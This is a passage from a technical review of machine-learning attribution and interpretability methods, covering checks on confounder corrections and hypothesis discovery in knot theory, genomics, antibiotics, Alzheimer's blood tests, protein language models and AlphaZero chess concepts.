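| Long film reviews | 91.0 | 93.1 | 1.6 |
| Yelp | 94.4 | 95.1 | 2.4 |
| IMDB | 91.2 | 91.9 | 1.3 |
| Amazon, films and television | 83.9 | 84.1 | 0.8 |

The last column shows each gain divided by its uncertainty after 15 runs per method. Only the gain on Yelp is clearly larger than chance variation, although it is encouraging that all four are positive. Much of the benefit came from fewer bad runs. On the long reviews, the standard deviation between runs fell from 4.4 to 2.4 points. The loss may be steering training away from poor solutions without making the classifier rely on the rationale. That would fit Friedrich and colleagues' finding that, with one explanation loss, arbitrary masks helped almost as much as correct ones.

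A developer who only wants accuracy could accept such a gain, but it is hard to predict when the gain will recur without knowing its cause. The activation-difference loss, which did well on the confounded pneumonia data, lowered AUROC from 0.76 to 0.60 when the training data had no link between view and disease. It also lowered AUROC from 0.93 to 0.63 on the heart task without confounding. GradMask and the penalty of Ross and colleagues caused no similar drops. Ferreira and colleagues also tried to predict which runs would do best on new sources. Neither accuracy on familiar data nor agreement with the rationale predicted this, so the runs had to be tested on data from elsewhere.

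A developer who wants to tell doctors that a network now examines the lungs needs more than an accuracy gain.

### A procedure for checking a correction

The following checks suit a correction for a known confounder. The first three need planning before training.

1. **Set aside balanced data.** Collect test images for every combination of class and confounder, in equal numbers, and a separate set for choosing the penalty weight. Fifty images per group is a reasonable minimum.
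2. **Train a control with the same masks but no explanation loss.** It can shuffle the pixels outside the mask, as Viviano and colleagues did, or replace the background, as in the controls of Chen and colleagues. Tune it as carefully as the correction.
3. **Repeat every kind of training with several seeds.** On the heart task, GradMask improved AUROC by 0.04. The standard error of that difference is 0.018 with ten runs per method but would be about 0.034 with three, too large to distinguish the gain from luck.
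4. **Compare the accuracy of each group.** The average alone can't distinguish a network that uses only the confounder from one that guesses.
5. **Insert and remove the confounder.** Keep each trained model fixed, edit test images in both directions and count how often the prediction changes. Make an edit of the same size somewhere harmless too, to see how many changes come from the editing itself.
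6. **Compute attributions with a method that training did not use.** It should work differently from the one in the loss. After an input-gradient penalty, for example, occlusion is a better check than another method based on local gradients.

Chen and colleagues give an example of the last step. Their loss uses an attribution method that ranks regions by searching for a small set that supports the prediction. On one benchmark, training with this loss raised the share of ResNet-101's heatmaps that hit the object from 45% to 56% under that method. The share also rose under two methods that the loss did not use, so the change was not specific to the training method. It went from 40% to 46% under RISE, which measures how the output changes when random parts of the image are covered, and from 38% to 49% under Grad-CAM. For CLIP, the share rose by less than 2 points even under the method used in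 training and fell slightly under Grad-CAM, so there was little change to confirm.

When the checks conflict, edits and group accuracies should count for more than attributions, because they measure what the model does.

| Group accuracies and edits | Attributions from an unused method | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Minority groups improve, and edits matter less | Move to the right evidence | The correction worked |
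| Minority groups improve, and edits matter less | Stay the same | The model changed, but the heatmaps can't show what it now uses |
| No improvement, and edits matter as much as before | Stay the same, although the trained method improves | Only the explanation changed |
| No improvement, and edits matter as much as before | Move to the right evidence | The model uses both kinds of evidence, or the confounder lies inside the mask |
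| The control improves just as much | Any result | The masks helped, and the explanation loss was unnecessary |

Some confounders cannot be edited cleanly. For example, erasing part of an X-ray taken from the front cannot turn it into one taken from the back, so developers have to rely on the group accuracies. If the groups are too small, a test set that reverses the confounder is more sensitive, because a network that relies on the confounder scores below chance rather than at chance. Developers should also cluster the corrected model's heatmaps again, because all six steps concern a confounder that was already known, and a network that has lost one shortcut may have learned another.

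## Deriving hypotheses from input attributions

Correcting a model requires someone who knows which evidence is wrong, but scientists can use the same attributions to learn from a model when nobody knows what the right evidence is. The model's predictions may be of little use to them. Mathematicians could compute the signature of a knot long before a network learned to predict it, and a biologist who trains a model on an experiment already has the measurements. In a press release from the Stowers Institute (2026), the biologist Julia Zeitlinger says that her team cares less about a model's predictions than about what it must have learned to make them.

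### From prediction to hypothesis

Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, describe a procedure for mathematics that carries over to other sciences. With the checks they made along the way, it has six steps:

1. Choose an input and an outcome that might be related, and collect many examples of both.
2. Train a model to predict the outcome, and compare its accuracy on new examples with a simple baseline.
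3. Compute attributions for many examples. Look for features or patterns that keep scoring highly, including after retraining.
4. Train a second model on those features alone, to see whether they are enough.
5. State a hypothesis that doesn't mention the model.
6. Look for cases where the hypothesis fails, revise it and repeat.

Researchers need to check a model's accuracy before interpreting its attributions, because the attributions of a model that does no better than the baseline only explain its guesses. If the model beats the baseline on new examples, the input must contain some information about the outcome.

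A network's failure to learn a relationship doesn't show that the relationship is absent. *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (Williamson, 2023) gives the example of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. The rule is simple and exact, but changing any digit changes the answer. A network trained on a tenth of all strings of length ten doesn't reliably get the rest right.

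The format of the input can also affect how well a network learns a task. In another of Williamson's examples, a network received the numbers 1 to 35 in scrambled order. It learned within seconds to predict where a number is followed by a smaller one. The same network struggled to get a single answer right when it had to predict which numbers n come later in the list than n + 1. The difference disappeared when the input was a matrix instead of a list.

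High accuracy does not rule out a shortcut either. In the genetics study below, the model was accurate partly because it had learned the biases of a laboratory enzyme.

### A theorem about knots

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians tell knots apart with invariants, quantities that stay the same however one deforms the loop without cutting it. One invariant, the signature $\sigma$, is a whole number that comes from algebra. The space around most knots also has a natural curved geometry, called hyperbolic, which provides other invariants, such as the volume of that space. Nobody had connected the signature to this geometry.

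Davies and colleagues computed invariants for about 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings and about a million random knots drawn with 80 crossings. They trained a network with three layers of 300 units to predict the signature from about a dozen geometric invariants. It was right for 78% of new knots, compared with a baseline of 25%. Its errors were never larger than 2, which is the gap between neighbouring values because a knot's signature is always even.

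For each input feature $x_i$, they then averaged the size of the gradient over all $N$ knots in the dataset:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

This is the input gradient again, but of the loss $L$ instead of the model's score. Averaging is appropriate because a mathematician wants a law about all knots, not an explanation for one. The researchers first put the features on a common scale, because otherwise $r_i$ would depend on the units of measurement. They also repeated the training ten times to see how much the values varied.

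Three features stood out, $\lambda$ and the real and imaginary parts of $\mu$, which all describe the surface of a tube around the knot. The tube is formed by thickening the knot until the tube touches itself. In the hyperbolic geometry, its surface unrolls into a flat parallelogram. One side, $\lambda$, runs along the knot, and the other, $\mu$, runs once around it. If $\lambda$ lies along the horizontal axis, $\mu$ is a complex number whose real part measures how far the parallelogram leans. A second network that received only these three features was as accurate as the first.

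The attributions did not reveal how the three combine. The mathematicians plotted the signature against the real part of $\mu$, saw a curved pattern, and defined a new quantity to explain it, the natural slope:

$$\text{slope} = \text{Re}(\lambda/\mu) = \frac{\lambda\,\text{Re}(\mu)}{|\mu|^2}$$

*The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021) gives two examples in which the slope is close to twice the signature. The stevedore knot has $\lambda = 3.93$ and $\mu = 0.72 + 1.02i$, so its slope is about 1.8, and its signature is 0. A knot with twelve crossings has $\lambda = 27.7$ and $\mu = -1.28 + 0.51i$, so its slope is about −18.6, and its signature is −8. A linear model that used only the slope was also 78% accurate, so the slope captured everything the first network had extracted from the geometry.

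### The conjecture that failed

The first conjecture was that the gap between slope and signature is limited by the volume of the space around the knot:

$$|2\sigma - \text{slope}| < c_1\,\text{vol} + c_2$$

for some constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. According to Lackenby (2022), in *The Signature and Natural Slope of Hyperbolic Knots*, the mathematicians verified it in millions of cases before they disproved it.

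A theorem in the knot paper shows why the bound fails. It considers three strands of a knot that run in the same direction and are twisted together $q$ full times. For large $q$, each further twist lowers the slope by about 9 and twice the signature by 8, so the gap between them grows by about 1. The volume stays below a fixed limit as $q$ grows, so the gap eventually exceeds any bound of this form. With an even number of strands, the slope and twice the signature fall at the same rate and the gap stays bounded.

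Heavily twisted knots are rare in both of the original datasets, so millions of confirmations were weak evidence. Davies and colleagues point out that a pattern found in this way holds only for the kind of examples sampled. To look for exceptions, they built about 36,000 knots from repeated twisting patterns, and some were counterexamples. Limited sampling is also why a shortcut can pass a test on data from the training source.

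The attributions also helped with the repair. One of the next most important features was the injectivity radius, which is small when the space around the knot contains a very short closed path. Twisting creates such paths. The corrected statement, which the mathematicians proved, is

$$|2\sigma - \text{slope}| \le c\,\frac{\text{vol}}{\text{inj}^3} ,$$

where inj is the injectivity radius. The largest value of $c$ that any of their examples required was 0.234. They also proved a version that bounds the gap by volume alone, after correcting the slope for short paths that link with the knot an odd number of times.

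The theorem has been proved, so its truth does not depend on whether the attributions were faithful. A misleading attribution would have wasted the mathematicians' time, but it would not have undermined the proof. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) therefore treats the theorem as a justified discovery, even though nobody fully understands the model used to make it.

### Whether simpler statistics would have been enough

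Davis (2021), in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, argues that the network's part in this was small. It showed only that three of about a dozen numbers largely predict the signature. Deep learning is most useful when the input has thousands of parts and no small subset is decisive, as with photographs. This problem had few features, a simple relationship and almost three million examples, so Davis thinks conventional statistics would probably have been enough.

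Davis didn't run that comparison, but later work supports the view that the problem was small. In *KAN* (2024), a network with about 200 parameters predicted the signature more accurately than the original network, which had about 300,000. A formula derived from such a small network, using only $\lambda$ and the real part of $\mu$, was 77.8% accurate. However, the small network's designers already knew the answer, and their network is itself a flexible nonlinear model.

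A linear regression on the raw features, the simplest method, might have found only one of the three features, the real part of $\mu$. Mirroring a knot flips the sign of its signature and of the real part of $\mu$, but leaves $\lambda$ and the imaginary part of $\mu$ unchanged. If a dataset contains mirror images in equal numbers, $\lambda$ and the imaginary part of $\mu$ therefore have no linear correlation with the signature. A decision tree, or a regression that included products of features, could have found these two as well.

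In *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, Halverson (2026) advises researchers to try simple methods first, because simple models often match deep networks on structured mathematical data. In string theory, Halverson's field, a logistic regression led researchers to a new conjecture, which they then proved.

In the 2023 survey, Williamson, a co-author of the *Nature* paper by Davies and colleagues, recommends deep learning for problems whose difficulty comes from the number of inputs, though he doesn't answer Davis directly. By that standard, the knot problem was a poor fit. Lackenby, another co-author, describes machine learning to mathematicians as essentially "non-linear regression" that doesn't provide an explicit formula. The two sides seem to disagree more about how much credit the network deserves than about what it did.

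The paper's second result is a better argument for deep learning, and Davis accepts that ordinary statistics could not have replaced the network in this case. Each pair of permutations has a graph, with up to 362,880 nodes in these data, and a short polynomial. A conjecture from the 1980s holds that the graph determines the polynomial. A network predicted the polynomial's coefficients with accuracies of 63% to 98% from the full graph, and 95.6% to 99% from a smaller graph suggested by earlier theory.

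For each graph, the researchers kept only the nodes with the largest gradients and counted which types of edge remained. One type, called extremal reflections, appeared more often than expected, although the network had never received the edge labels. The mathematicians had not anticipated this pattern, which led them to split each graph into two simpler parts. They proved that at least one such split gives the polynomial through a short formula. They also conjectured that every such split works, and checked this on about three million graphs. A proof would settle the original conjecture for permutations.

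Williamson notes that this kind of gradient attribution is apparently very brittle in real-world applications. The attributions for a single trained network did change from run to run, and only the totals over many graphs and ten retrainings were stable. A researcher who had trained one network and studied a few graphs could easily have pursued a pattern that would not appear in the next run.

The training objective also limits what the procedure can find. *How to Use Deep Learning to Identify Sufficient Conditions* (2025) applied the procedure to a problem in combinatorics, and the results pointed to a known theorem only after the researchers changed the objective to favour precision, so that the model's positive answers would almost always be right. The original objective suits "if and only if" statements, while the new one suits "if, then" statements.

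AI systems now also produce proofs themselves. Halverson reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946.

### Finding the DNA sequences that matter

A hypothesis about DNA can't be proved, so it has to be tested by experiment. Cells control their genes partly through transcription factors, proteins that bind to short DNA sequences called motifs. An experiment can measure where a protein binds along the genome, but not which bases caused it to bind there. BPNet, a neural network that Zeitlinger's team developed in 2021, takes a stretch of DNA and predicts this measurement at every base.

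Researchers extract motifs from such a model in two stages. The attribution method DeepSHAP compares the model's outputs for the real sequence and for shuffled versions of it, and divides the difference among the bases. The program TF-MoDISco then collects short runs of high-scoring bases from across the genome and groups similar ones into motifs. Researchers also cluster heatmaps to find shortcuts, but here they hope the clusters reflect real biology. In mouse stem cells, BPNet's attributions showed that the binding of the protein Nanog depends strongly on other proteins' motifs, including one that Oct4 and Sox2 share.

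These attributions give each base one score for its effect on the whole predicted region, so opposite effects can cancel. *Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models* (McAnany, Weilert and colleagues, 2026) introduces pairwise influence by sequence attribution (PISA), which computes a separate score $P_{i \to j}$ for the contribution of each base $i$ to the prediction at each base $j$.

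A motif that lowers the prediction by 6 at its centre and raises it by 3 on either side has a total score of 0. The older method would miss it, but all three effects appear in the table. McAnany and colleagues found such a motif in fruit fly embryos, a repeat of the bases C and A that makes the DNA less accessible at its centre and slightly more accessible on either side. When they replaced 712 of these repeats with random bases in the model's input, the predicted dip disappeared and the total hardly changed.

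The table also shows that the Oct4-Sox2 motif affected predictions over about 150 bases, while Nanog's motif affected them only close by. Biologists already knew that Oct4 and Sox2 can open tightly packed DNA and that Nanog can't, so this result was a useful check on the method.

### A bias removed and a pattern found

The study mainly concerns nucleosomes, the spools of protein around which cells wrap about 150 bases of DNA at a time. To map them, biologists digest the exposed DNA with an enzyme, MNase, and sequence the fragments that the nucleosomes protected. But MNase cuts more readily where the bases A and T are common. A model trained on such data from yeast learned both the nucleosome positions and the enzyme's bias. Charles McAnany says in the press release that the model "got the answer right, but not only for the reason we expected".

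In the PISA table, the enzyme's preference appeared as a strong band along the diagonal, because a base affects cutting only at its own position and close by. A nucleosome has two ends, and the model predicted the two ends separately, which made it possible to isolate the bias. A base that helps to position a nucleosome should affect both ends equally, while a base that only attracts the enzyme affects the end it is near. For a base near the left end, therefore,

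$$P_{\text{left}} = \text{nucleosome effect} + \text{enzyme effect}, \qquad P_{\text{right}} = \text{nucleosome effect} .$$

If a base contributes 5 to the left end and 2 to the right end, the enzyme effect is 3. To match up the ends, the researchers shifted one table against the other until the two agreed best away from the diagonal. The best shift was 179 bases, close to the average fragment length.

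Adding up the enzyme effects at each position gave an estimate of the bias along the whole genome. McAnany and colleagues trained one model on this estimate, froze it, and trained a second model so that the two together reproduced the experiment:

$$\ln p_{\text{enzyme}} + \ln p_{\text{nucleosome}} = \ln p_{\text{experiment}}$$

The first model already accounts for the enzyme's preference, so learning it again would do little to improve the second model's fit. After this correction, the diagonal band was largely gone. Two other corrections, one based on cutting DNA without nucleosomes and one on a statistical tool, left more of the bias in place. This comparison isn't independent evidence, because it used PISA, the method that had defined the correction. Separately, the first model had learned no transcription factor motifs, which suggests that the correction had not removed them along with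 the bias.

An explanation loss would have been a poor choice here. An expert who knew about the enzyme might have penalised the model for using sequences rich in A and T. But long runs of A resist bending and help position nucleosomes, so the penalty would have suppressed a real signal. PISA could separate the enzyme's effect from this signal because they act at different distances, even where they involve the same bases.

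Before the correction, motifs that reflected the enzyme's preference obscured the biological ones. The corrected model's attributions yielded four clear motifs. Two are binding sites for the proteins Abf1 and Reb1, each of which lines up four or five nucleosomes. The third is the binding site for the protein Rsc3, and the fourth is a run of A's. Biologists already knew all four, but the model located 12,791 runs of A's that affect nucleosomes. Ordinary motif searches can't distinguish these from the many runs that don't.

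The new hypothesis came from the PISA plots, where the effect of a motif often extended much further to one side than to the other, as if something blocked it. McAnany and colleagues looked for possible barriers with the insertion test that auditors use to find shortcuts. In the model's input, they inserted a motif at each position of the yeast genome in turn and recorded whether its effect extended further to the left or to the right. They repeated this with four motifs and marked a barrier wherever the direction switched from left to right.

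They found 4,498 barriers. More than half lie within 100 bases of a known domain boundary, a place that separates neighbouring regions of folded DNA. Biologists normally find these boundaries with Micro-C, an expensive experiment that measures which parts of the genome touch. Some overlap is expected, because both barriers and boundaries tend to lie near the starts of genes. However, the Abf1 motif was more tightly concentrated around the barriers than around the Micro-C boundaries, which suggests that the model locates boundaries more precisely than Micro-C does. Many barriers consist of several runs of A, and nobody knows how these work, since no known yeast transcription factor binds to them.

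To test the model in living cells, the researchers searched for up to three mutations that would move a nucleosome off a chosen binding site. In one design, two of the mutations created a new Abf1 motif. When the researchers made the mutations in yeast, the nucleosome moved as predicted. A second design also worked, but in a third strain the model wrongly predicted a stable nucleosome. The press release mentions only that the predictions worked. These experiments tested whether the model can predict a nucleosome's position, not whether the barriers organise genome folding. The evidence for that hypothesis is still the overlap with Micro-C and the simulated insertions.

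### A class of antibiotics

In drug discovery, a model's predictions are useful in themselves. *A Computational Workflow Integrating Explainable AI and Database Mining* describes how Stokes and colleagues trained a network on 2,335 compounds tested against the bacterium *E. coli* and used it to find halicin, a new antibiotic. But chemists can learn little from a single molecule about which others to try. They would rather have a structural class, a family of molecules that share an active core, as the penicillins do, because they can then vary the rest of the molecule to make it safer or more potent.

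In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Wong and colleagues searched for such classes. According to the review *Advances in deep learning for antimicrobial research*, they measured the antibiotic activity of 39,312 compounds and their toxicity to human cells. They then used graph neural networks, which represent a molecule as atoms joined by bonds, to predict both properties for 12,076,365 compounds.

For compounds with high predicted activity and low predicted toxicity, they looked for the substructure responsible for the predicted activity, a small connected piece that still gets a high activity score by itself. The search starts with the whole molecule, removes a few atoms or a ring from the edge, scores what is left and repeats. There are too many sequences of removals to try them all, so the search uses Monte Carlo tree search, which mostly tries those that have worked best so far.

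Suppose a molecule consists of three linked parts, A, B and C, and scores 0.9. It scores 0.85 without A and 0.8 without both A and C. Removing anything from B lowers the score to 0.1, so the search returns B. Like Chen and colleagues' method for images, the search finds evidence sufficient for a prediction instead of scoring every part. A chemist can also look up the result in a database of molecules.

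As with occlusion, the score may be unreliable if a fragment is unlike anything in the training data. Wong and colleagues therefore treated each substructure shared by several promising compounds as a hypothesis that other compounds containing it would also kill bacteria. They tested 283 compounds in the laboratory, and those active against *Staphylococcus aureus* came disproportionately from the predicted classes.

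One class worked against MRSA, a strain of this bacterium that resists common antibiotics, and against resistant enterococci. In mice with MRSA infections of the skin or thigh, it reduced the number of bacteria about tenfold. The class has not led to an approved drug, and the mouse results do not show whether it would be safe and effective in people.

### What the experts contributed

In all three cases, the researchers could obtain many examples, and the parts of the input were things that experts already had names for. Each hypothesis also made claims that someone could check without trusting the model. The experts' contributions differed more:

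| | Knots | Yeast nucleosomes | Antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Chose which invariants to compare | Chose to predict the two ends of each fragment separately | Measured activity and toxicity |
| What the attributions gave | Three important features | Motifs whose effects lean to one side | Substructures shared by promising compounds |
| From pattern to hypothesis | Invented the natural slope | Guessed that something blocks the effects | Proposed that each shared substructure defines a class |
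| Test | Counterexamples, then a proof | Simulated insertions, Micro-C data and three edited strains | 283 compounds, then mice |

Researchers had to invent the least for the antibiotic hypothesis, because finding a substructure that accounts for the prediction nearly gives a hypothesis about other molecules that contain it. They had to invent the most for the knot theorem, because attribution can only rank the parts of the input, and the natural slope was a combination of those parts. A network may compute such a combination internally, so researchers can also look for hypotheses among its internal features.

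## Deriving hypotheses from a model's internal concepts

Attribution works best when the evidence lies in particular parts of the input, such as a motif in a DNA sequence. Some evidence, such as the length of a DNA fragment, isn't located in any particular part. Fragments of 150 and 170 bases can contain almost the same sequence, and no single base makes one of them short. A heatmap would probably spread faint scores across the fragment, and a biologist would be unlikely to infer from it that length mattered. Similarly, a chess plan unfolds over several moves, so no single square shows it.

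A network that uses such evidence has to compute it from the input, and the result may have its own direction in the network's activations. Researchers who have a candidate in mind can train a probe, a simple model that predicts the candidate from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Researchers without a candidate can look for one with a sparse autoencoder, or by comparing the activations for an option the network chose with those for options it rejected.

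### Fragment length in a blood test for Alzheimer's disease

Dying cells release short fragments of DNA into the blood. Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model built by the company Prima Mente, processes these fragments as sequences of bases and methyl groups. It was trained on 1.9 trillion such symbols. To detect Alzheimer's disease, Prima Mente added a classifier that combines the model's activations for a person's fragments region by region, then combines the regions into one prediction. The classifier was trained on data from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had been diagnosed with Alzheimer's.

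In January 2026, Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, reported that probes on the model's last layer could accurately recover a fragment's methylation and length, but recovered less about where in the genome the fragment came from. To find out which information the classifier used, Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and computed gradient attributions for its features instead of for the bases. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. This was surprising partly because the data favoured methylation, as Prima Mente had kept only fragments from regions where methylation differs between relevant cell types.

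Fragment length is a plausible signal. A nucleosome protects about 147 bases of DNA, or 167 with the DNA that links it to the next one, so changes in how cells package their DNA or die could change fragment lengths. Goodfire also argues that the model treats these two lengths specially, because its activations for different lengths form a U-shaped curve whose curvature changes there. But the company's post describes the curvature at 167 bases as a minimum in one passage and a peak in another, so the shape adds little support.

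The researchers then tested the idea without the network. They computed seven measures of fragment length, such as the median and the share of fragments shorter than a nucleosome core, in each of 354 regions. That gave 2,478 candidate features for only 81 people, so many would predict the disease by chance. To reduce this risk, they repeated the selection on 100 random resamples of the training data and kept the 11 features chosen at least 90 times. They also replaced each measurement with its rank among the same person's regions. For example, if storage had shortened all of one person's fragments equally, the ranks of the median lengths would stay the same.

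The first row shows the result of a logistic regression on the 11 features, tested on 25 people from a separate cohort. The other rows show the results of applying the same selection procedure to markers from earlier research.

| Features | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
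| Length and cell types | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length probably carries some information, since its interval lies above 0.5. It is much less certain that fragment length is better than methylation, because the two intervals overlap widely. If about half of the 25 people had Alzheimer's, moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by about 0.08, which is more than the gain from adding the older markers.

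On a Parkinson's dataset, the final classifier had an AUROC of 0.51 (0.41 to 0.62). Goodfire takes this as a sign that the signal could distinguish Alzheimer's from other brain diseases. But we would also expect an AUROC near 0.5 if the classifier had learned something about how the Alzheimer's samples were collected. The separate test cohort makes such an artefact less likely, but can't rule out that both cohorts shared a difference in how samples from patients and healthy people were handled.

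The regression shows that fragment length is informative by itself, but it doesn't show whether Pleiades depends on length. An insertion test could address this by shortening fragments in the model's input and measuring how the prediction changes.

The network's contribution is also open to question. Researchers already use fragment lengths to look for early cancer, and anyone who thought of trying them on Alzheimer's could have run the same regression without Pleiades. Goodfire makes a modest claim for the method, describing it as "hypothesis triage", a way of deciding which of many possible signals to test first.

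Both companies have a commercial interest in the result. Goodfire presents the work as a customer story, and Prima Mente is developing Pleiades as a diagnostic product. Goodfire says that validation in larger cohorts is under way, but no results for the fragment-length classifier appear to be public yet. According to GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, Prima Mente is using Pleiades in a clinical study at 15 British sites. That study could show whether the whole model is useful to doctors, but a good result would not establish that fragment length is what makes it useful.

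### Known and unknown concepts in protein models

Protein language models learn to predict hidden amino acids, the building blocks of a protein, from the rest of the sequence. Biologists have annotated many proteins, so researchers can check how many known concepts an autoencoder recovers before they interpret the features that match none of them.

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) did this for the smallest version of ESM-2, a widely used protein model. They expanded the 320 neurons in each of its six layers into 10,240 features. They then compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database, and counted a match if the F1 score was above 0.5.

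Selecting features by ordinary F1 score would have missed many good ones. For example, one feature responds to two amino acids in every tyrosine recombinase domain, a functional unit hundreds of amino acids long. It never responds elsewhere in the test set, but covers only 1.1% of the amino acids in these domains, so its F1 score would be about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore counted a domain as found if the feature responded anywhere inside it, which raises this feature's score to 1.

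By this measure, up to 2,548 features in a layer matched a known concept, compared with at most 46 neurons. The features covered up to 143 different concepts, while the neurons covered 15. The measure is generous because it requires only one correct amino acid per domain, but a control suggests the matches are real. When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights and trained new autoencoders, no feature matched a biological concept, although hundreds still matched single types of amino acid.

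Larger models seem to contain more recognisable concepts. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found 233 of 476 concepts in a 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2, and between 72 and 95 in the smallest version. The counts for the smallest version are well below Simon and Zou's, so they also depend on the autoencoder and the matching method.

Fewer than 20% of the features in *InterPLM* matched any Swiss-Prot concept. The rest may include unknown biology, but also artefacts and known biology that the database doesn't label. Simon and Zou asked the language model Claude to describe 1,200 features from examples of proteins that activate them. To check the descriptions, they had Claude use them to predict how strongly other proteins would activate each feature. The median correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.72. But Claude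 also saw the proteins' database entries, so the descriptions probably lean towards biology that is already documented.

Some apparent mistakes by features turned out to be missing labels in the Swiss-Prot database. One feature marks a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a short motif that binds metal ions. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had a Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. Another database, InterPro, already listed the motif for the remaining protein, so the label was missing from Swiss-Prot. A second feature revealed a missing label for an enzyme domain in the same way. Simon and Zou also proposed binding sites in bacterial enzymes that lacked such labels in Swiss-Prot, but these proposals still need validation.

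*From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, Bai and colleagues, 2025) starts from properties that biologists want to explain. The researchers trained linear models to predict each property from the autoencoder features of a 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2, and examined the features with the largest weights. For proteins that go to the cell's nucleus, these included features for nuclear localisation signals, short sequences that let a protein enter the nucleus. For proteins that leave the cell, they included features for signal peptides, which direct a protein out. Biologists already knew about both kinds of signal, but the method would have pointed to them even if they had been unknown.

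Other features that predicted well were less informative. In the middle layers, predictions of how much heat a protein withstands relied mainly on counts of particular amino acids. In an early layer, the strongest feature for disordered regions, which have no fixed shape, marked the start of the protein. This works as a shortcut because many proteins are disordered there.

These cases matter when interpreting a feature that nobody recognises. Adams and colleagues found that runs of the amino acid alanine predicted that a protein sits in a membrane, but the reason is unclear. They suggest that the feature could reflect a bias in the training data, a limitation of ESM-2 or the autoencoder, or an undiscovered mechanism. They also studied human proteins that hamster cells fail to produce. The feature that best predicted failure marks a site that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with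 energy, so they hypothesise that these proteins might disrupt the host cell's metabolism. They leave experimental tests of unexplained features to future work.

The third study, *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations* (Gujral, Bafna and colleagues, 2025), came from MIT. The features it found mostly represented protein families and certain functions, including metabolic processes, according to MIT News' *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*. Gujral said researchers might learn new biology from such models when the models are much more powerful. All three studies recovered known biology, and two proposed something new, but none of the proposals has reported laboratory confirmation.

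Existing laboratory data support some of the known concepts. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compared autoencoder features with experiments that measure the effects of many mutations. Mutations that weakened a feature at more positions caused a greater loss of protein function. The autoencoder had not learned from these measurements, so the agreement is good evidence that the features track something relevant to protein function. But the researchers had selected features that match known annotations, so the result doesn't confirm a new concept.

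A feature's label can also be less reliable than its best examples suggest. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA language model, reported a feature for prophages, viral DNA that has inserted itself into a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark by other researchers, tested that feature on new genomes. It clearly marked the prophages in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or responded to other sequences. Its average score was 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations. The feature did respectably for one that emerged without labels, but someone who had seen only the genomes where it worked well would have trusted it too much.

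Labelling features has become much easier, but experiments have not sped up in the same way, so researchers now have far more candidate concepts than they can test. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes a dictionary of 16,384 features from a newer protein model, all annotated by GPT-5 agents. By contrast, one database of short protein motifs contained only about 350 in 2025, and *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* explains that identifying a motif by experiment is slow and laborious.

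### Finding new chess concepts in AlphaZero

In chess, researchers can test a candidate concept in minutes by checking whether it helps someone find better moves. AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without studying any human games, and became stronger than any person. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search uses the network to explore possible continuations.

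*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many human chess concepts in the network's activations. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that human players lack, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

To find positions where AlphaZero might be using a new concept, they first took two versions of it from late in training, 75 rating points apart, and kept positions from its games where the two preferred different moves. By the usual rating formula, the stronger version would score about 61% against the weaker one, so whatever separates them is something AlphaZero learned late.

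For each position, the tree search provides the line of play that AlphaZero prefers and some inferior lines. Let $z_t^+$ be the network's activations after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_t^-$ those after $t$ moves of an inferior one. The concept vector $v$ is the solution of

$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for every } t ,$$

where $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the sizes of the vector's entries. Minimising it drives most entries to zero. As written, a vector of zeros would satisfy every condition, so the calculation needs a minimum gap between the two sides.

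Suppose a layer has two neurons, the minimum gap is 1, and over three moves the activations of the preferred line exceed those of the inferior line by (1, 0), (2, −1) and (3, 0). The first move requires the first entry of $v$ to be at least 1. The vector (1, 0) meets that condition and gives gaps of 1, 2 and 3, so it is the smallest solution. The concept is whatever the first neuron represents, and AlphaZero's plan increases it at every step. If a plan works by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality.

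The real layers have 16,384 neurons, and a few lines of play provide only a few conditions, so many vectors would satisfy them, including some that fit a single position by coincidence. Schut and colleagues added inferior lines that branch off at later moves, which narrows the choice, and then filtered the vectors in two ways.

**Is the concept teachable?** They collected other positions in which the same vector satisfies the inequalities, and called them prototypes. For the student, they used the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's move on fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student to imitate the final version on some prototypes and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

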